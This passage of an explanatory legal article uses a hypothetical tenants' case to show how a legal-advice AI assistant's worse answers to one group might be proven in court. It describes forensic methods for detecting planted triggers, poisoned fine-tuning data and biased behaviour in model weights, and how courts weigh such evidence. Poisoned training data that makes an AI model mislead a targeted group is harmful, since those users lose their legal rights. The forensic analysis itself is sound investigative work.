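The association also needs other users' conversations, because its members' logs don't show how the assistant treated everyone else. Judges have ordered disclosure on this scale before. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

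A party can win access to the other side's documents and still fail to follow up on what they show. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London and tried to prove that some of the copying of its photos for training took place in the UK. Getty dropped that claim after Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training ran on servers outside the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* blames the failure partly on Stability's limited records and partly on Getty, which did not properly follow up leads in the documents it received and so could not ask the judge to hold the gaps in them against Stability. If the contractor's files refer to a folder of letters that nobody has produced, the association's lawyers should demand it immediately, in writing.

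### New rules in the European Union

Claimants in many EU countries have much weaker powers to demand documents. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes this for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might exclude the publisher of the base model but not a company that builds a commercial assistant on it. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so an assistant that gave wrong deadlines in March 2026 would probably fall outside the new rules.

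Under the new directive, a person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a lot when the evidence is a file of several billion numbers.

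The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. This lower standard of proof could be the most useful part of the directive for a claimant who can't afford months of work on the model's weights and activations.

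The directive may help the tenants less than these rules suggest. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not create liability alone, so losing a tenancy might not count unless it also made the tenant ill. The company could also argue that a wrong deadline is information rather than a defect in software. European courts have rejected a product liability claim over bad health advice in a newspaper, though an assistant that generates its own answers is a different kind of product.

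The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logs (Article 12), monitoring after release (Article 72) and reports of serious incidents (Article 73) for high-risk systems. Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days, and those who deploy the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. A product without the required logging can also trigger the directive's presumption of a defect.

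The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for many systems. Afroze reported in May 2026 that no postponement had yet been adopted, so the association's lawyer should check which version applied on the day of each wrong answer. The assistant may not be high-risk at all, which is a more basic problem. The Act's category for the justice system covers tools meant for courts and for similar use in settling disputes, and probably excludes an assistant that advises tenants.

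### Which claims require intent

The association could sue over the same wrong deadline in several ways, and some of them don't depend on why the model gave it. The details vary between countries and US states, but the usual position is:

| Claim | Is intent necessary? | Main obstacle for the tenants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product liability | No. A defect has to have caused the harm | Courts may not treat an answer as a product, and many exclude purely financial loss |
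| Negligence | No. The defendant has to have failed to take reasonable care | The company may deny a duty to users, or point to a warning to consult a lawyer |
| Discrimination by effect | No. A practice has to harm a protected group disproportionately without good reason | Belonging to a tenants' association is rarely a protected characteristic |
| Deliberate discrimination | Yes | The same, with the added need to prove purpose |
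| Fraud | Yes. The defendant has to have known the statement was false, or not cared, and meant people to rely on it | The person who knew may not be the one who trained the model |
| Criminal charges | Usually intent or knowledge, beyond reasonable doubt | A prosecutor normally has to bring the case |

Targeting is a more serious accusation than negligence, but it does not necessarily make a better lawsuit. To succeed in negligence, a member needs to show that the company carelessly let the assistant give a wrong deadline and that she relied on it, but not that the assistant gave gardeners a better one. The 6% of other users who got the wrong deadline might have the same claim. A court would probably also ask whether a timely appeal could have saved her home, which testing the model cannot establish.

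Discrimination claims bring a further difficulty, because an average difference between groups doesn't show that membership caused one particular member's wrong answer. In the 400 pairs, members got 60 wrong answers and other users got 24, so about 36 of the members' 60 can be put down to membership:

share due to membership = (60 − 24) / 60 = 60%

This is above the 50% that "more likely than not" requires. American courts have faced the same question in cases about drugs and chemicals, and some look for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk. Here the risk is 2.5 times as high. But with 400 pairs, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, and a ratio of 1.7 would put the share at only 41%. The examiner would need roughly 1,200 pairs with the same results to get the whole interval above 2. For a single member, it would take less work to replay her saved conversation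 a few hundred times, with and without the signs of membership.

An expert should be careful with the word "intended", even after finding a damning email. In a federal criminal trial, Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence prohibits experts from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. Civil courts allow experts to say more about intent, but the examiner has no special skill in inferring it from an email.

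### Applying the Daubert factors

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side calling the expert has to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges often assess a method using the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow: testing, error rate, peer review, standards for its use and general acceptance. A method can fail on one factor and still be admissible.

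**Testing.** This factor concerns whether an experiment could show that a method is wrong, and all four main kinds of method can be tested this way. The company can rerun the matched pairs, compare weights in fine-tunes whose history it knows, and scan models with planted triggers. It can test tracing by removing the membership representation and checking whether members' errors fall, as they should if the tracing is correct. Afroze objects that success on a curated test set doesn't establish that a system works in real conditions. The company can address this by testing each method on altered copies of the tenants' own base model.

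**Error rate.** For the matched-pair test, the examiner can measure false alarms directly by comparing groups that should get equal treatment, such as a gardening club and a chess club. With the usual 5% threshold, about one such comparison in 20 should show a significant gap by chance, and six in 20 would mean the test was faulty. For weight comparison, the best available figures come from small models. The false positive rate of Microsoft's trigger scanner was measured on only 13 clean models. Tracing has the weakest support because nobody has measured the error rate of the full procedure, which is to find a direction, remove it and conclude that it caused the behaviour.

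A judge might not require an error rate specific to the kind of case being tried. In United States v. Gissantaner (2021), a federal appeals court allowed evidence from the DNA program STRmix. Afroze criticizes the decision because the court did not require separate error rates for different kinds of sample. The tenants' examiner should still supply the error rate for a 9-point gap, because an average over easily detected backdoors is a poor guide to it.

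**Peer review.** This factor is about whether other specialists have had a fair chance to find mistakes. Much research on model forensics appears as preprints, which other researchers test by trying to repeat the work, as in the failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's DeepSeek result. Proprietary tools are harder to defend because their makers may refuse to reveal how they work. The examiner should use software that the company's expert can also run.

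There is no settled protocol for examining a disputed language model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that established guides to digital evidence, such as ISO/IEC 27037, cover file handling and chain of custody but do not describe weights, checkpoints or retrieved context in detail. The examiner can partly make up for this by giving a written plan to someone neutral before the first run. If the plan called for 400 pairs and the report has 400, the company will find it hard to argue that the examiner stopped testing once the results looked favorable.

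**General acceptance.** Matched pairs have a long history in housing disputes. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue. A matched-pair test of a model follows the same logic and uses ordinary statistics. Subtracting one set of weights from another is uncontroversial, but specialists have no agreed way to interpret the result. Trigger scanners are too new for general acceptance, and researchers still dispute what many tracing experiments show. Some state courts make general acceptance the main test rather than one factor among several, and tracing evidence would be hardest to get admitted there.

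The judge will also ask whether the method supports the particular conclusion. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The same test could therefore be admissible to support one conclusion but not another.

| Method | A conclusion likely to be admissible | A conclusion at risk of exclusion |
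| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | The assistant gives members the wrong deadline more often | The contractor caused the difference |
| Weight comparison | The suspect model came from this base model, and later training changed it | These particular weights produce the wrong deadline |
| Trigger scanner | The scanner suggested a phrase, which the examiner then tested | The model is clean because the scanner found nothing |
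| Internal tracing | Editing this representation reduced members' wrong answers | The model recognizes members and wants to harm them |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect findings from black-box access to be the hardest to get admitted. That seems right for claims about cause, but these findings are probably the easiest to get admitted when the claim is that members of the targeted group get worse answers. A jury can read two questions and two answers, while lawyers would have to argue at length over whether to admit testimony about a direction in a list of 4,096 numbers.

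### When a machine is the witness

Suppose the association can't afford an expert, so a paralegal runs an automated auditor such as Petri and offers a printout of its conclusion in court. Rule 702 regulates AI that a testifying expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

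A federal advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The committee published the draft in August 2025. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, and many criticized the term "machine-generated" as too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness testified to finding no case, as of January, in which anyone had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

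In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, according to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, took no action in June.

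*Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts who appeared before the advisory committee in Boston on October 15 struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. The distinction is hard to draw because the revised definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives that people set, which could cover a simple probe as well as an automated auditor. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rules instead. The committee thought those rules probably don't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

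The draft is still a good checklist for anyone who uses an automated auditor. According to the committee's note, judges should consider whether the system has passed tests in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output and whether independent evaluators have had access. If an auditor is built on a commercial model, its output could become impossible to reproduce as soon as the provider retires that model. In the tenants' case, the examiner can avoid many of these problems by having people read the 800 answers and count the wrong deadlines.

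The association is offering the assistant's answer of "thirty days" only to prove what the assistant told its members, so the model's unreliability on the law is no reason to exclude it. The company might instead claim that members faked their screenshots. Federal courts currently require little evidence that an exhibit is authentic. The committee has drafted a stricter rule for suspected deepfakes but is holding it in reserve, and the rule would apply only after the challenger had produced some evidence of fabrication. The simplest way to rebut a claim of fakery would be to match the screenshots to entries in the company's logs.

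### What courts have found in weights

In November 2025, two courts decided within a week of each other whether a model's weights contained copies of copyrighted works. Neither case was about targeting, but they show what evidence judges may accept about a model's contents.

In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?", with web search off, and compared the answers with the originals. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), accepted this comparison as proof that the models had memorized the lyrics. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify where the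 text was stored, but the court held that a work can be fixed in a model even when it is spread across the weights and nobody can point to a distinct block of data.

The court drew on published research as well as the answers, and concluded that the matches were too long and complex to be a coincidence, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. A user who provokes an output might be responsible instead, but asking simple questions isn't enough.

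OpenAI has appealed. It says its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that users can simply retrieve, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno, which has said it will appeal too. The court compared Suno's model with a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still reproduces a recognizable work, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

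The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photos. Stability replied that the weights held only statistical relationships, from which nobody could reconstruct the photos. According to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, the judge held that the model did not contain or store copies. An "infringing copy" under the British statute must have contained a copy at some point, so it was not enough that the photos had influenced the weights. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

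The conflict between the Suno and Getty rulings is more complicated than the direct contradiction The Freelance describes. The courts applied different statutes to different kinds of model. Outputs were the main evidence in Munich, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about the generator's outputs before judgment.

The German court's reasoning helps the tenants. If a court can find lyrics in a model without knowing which weights hold them, it can presumably find a tendency to give members the wrong deadline without knowing which weights produce it. But the tenants need hundreds of pairs and a control group, while GEMA needed only a few screenshots, because a model can easily answer "thirty" by luck but is very unlikely to reproduce a verse of "Atemlos" that way. The lyrics also were not evidence of purpose, which GEMA did not have to prove.

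Getty's trademark claim succeeded only for a few early images that reproduced its watermarks. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* concludes from this that such claims need evidence tied to particular model versions and realistic user behaviour. The tenants' examiner should therefore connect every result to the file that was running in March and to questions that members would really ask.

Neither dispute depended on an experiment in which an expert edits activations and measures the effect, so a judge deciding whether to admit the tenants' tracing results would get little help from either case.

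### Wording the conclusions

Imagine that the tenants' examiner has finished. The gap appears with the suspect weights under either system prompt, and it is absent from the base model. A backup from March matches the weights in hand. Repeating the contractor's training reproduces the gap, and changing "thirty" to "ten" in the association's letters removes it. The letters are genuine, and the contractor also kept other organizations' outdated letters. A suitable statement of findings would be:

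1. **Worse treatment: very strong support.** In 400 separately written pairs of questions, the suspect model gave the wrong deadline to members in 15% of cases and to other users in 6%. The results are far more probable if the model treats members worse than if it treats both groups alike. They apply to users who name the association or use its template letter.
2. **Cause in the weights: strong support.** The gap remains without stored notes, retrieved documents or the company's system prompt. The base model does not show it under the same conditions. Moving one internal representation of membership to the level of other users reduced members' wrong answers from 15% to 7%, which is consistent with this finding but is not its main basis.
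3. **A particular round of training: strong support.** The file that the contractor delivered already has the gap. Five repetitions of its training produced similar gaps. Five repetitions with the deadline corrected in the letters did not.
4. **Intent: no support for deliberate targeting.** The findings are more probable if someone carelessly included outdated letters than if someone chose them to harm members. They do not exclude deliberate choice.
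5. **Responsible party: limited support.** The contractor's records show that its account started the training. The examination does not establish who added the letters or whether that person knew that the law had changed.

The phrase "very strong support" can refer to a number. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has a verbal scale on which it means a likelihood ratio between 10,000 and one million. Of the 56 pairs in which only one answer was wrong, 46 went against the member. Let p be the probability that such a pair goes against the member. Equal treatment means p = ½, and worse treatment means that p lies somewhere between ½ and 1. If every value in that range is equally plausible beforehand, the ratio is:

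LR = [2 × ∫ p⁴⁶(1 − p)¹⁰ dp, from ½ to 1] / (½)⁵⁶ ≈ 71,000

A different assumption about p would change the ratio, but none could raise it above about 280,000. The ratio would be much lower if many of the questions came from the same templates. It concerns only the first finding, so an expert would be seriously wrong to tell the jury that the odds were 71,000 to one against the contractor.

The grades fall from the first finding to the last, and the company's lawyer will try to use the weakness of the last two against the first three. The examiner should expect questions like these:

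| Question in cross-examination | A fair answer |
| --- | --- |
| Didn't the assistant give members the correct deadline 85% of the time? | Yes. It also gave them the wrong one two and a half times as often as other users |
| Can you show the jury which weights contain the rule? | No. The evidence is that the gap comes with these weights and disappears when the same training uses corrected letters |
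| Isn't your internal edit something that never happens to a real user? | It is. The first three findings would stand without it |
| How many tests did you run that you haven't mentioned? | None. The report lists every test, including the scanner that found nothing |
| Could another expert have chosen different questions and found no gap? | Possibly, with few questions or different cues. The company had the plan and could have run its own |
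| Did an AI help you score the answers or write your report? | If so, the examiner should say where, and produce the prompts and the results of the human checks |
| So you have no evidence that my client meant to hurt anybody? | Correct. The findings favor an accident |

It is no longer unusual for experts to be questioned about their use of AI. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write a report. Baker Botts notes that only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompts the other side may see, so the examiner should write every prompt assuming that the company's lawyer will read it aloud.
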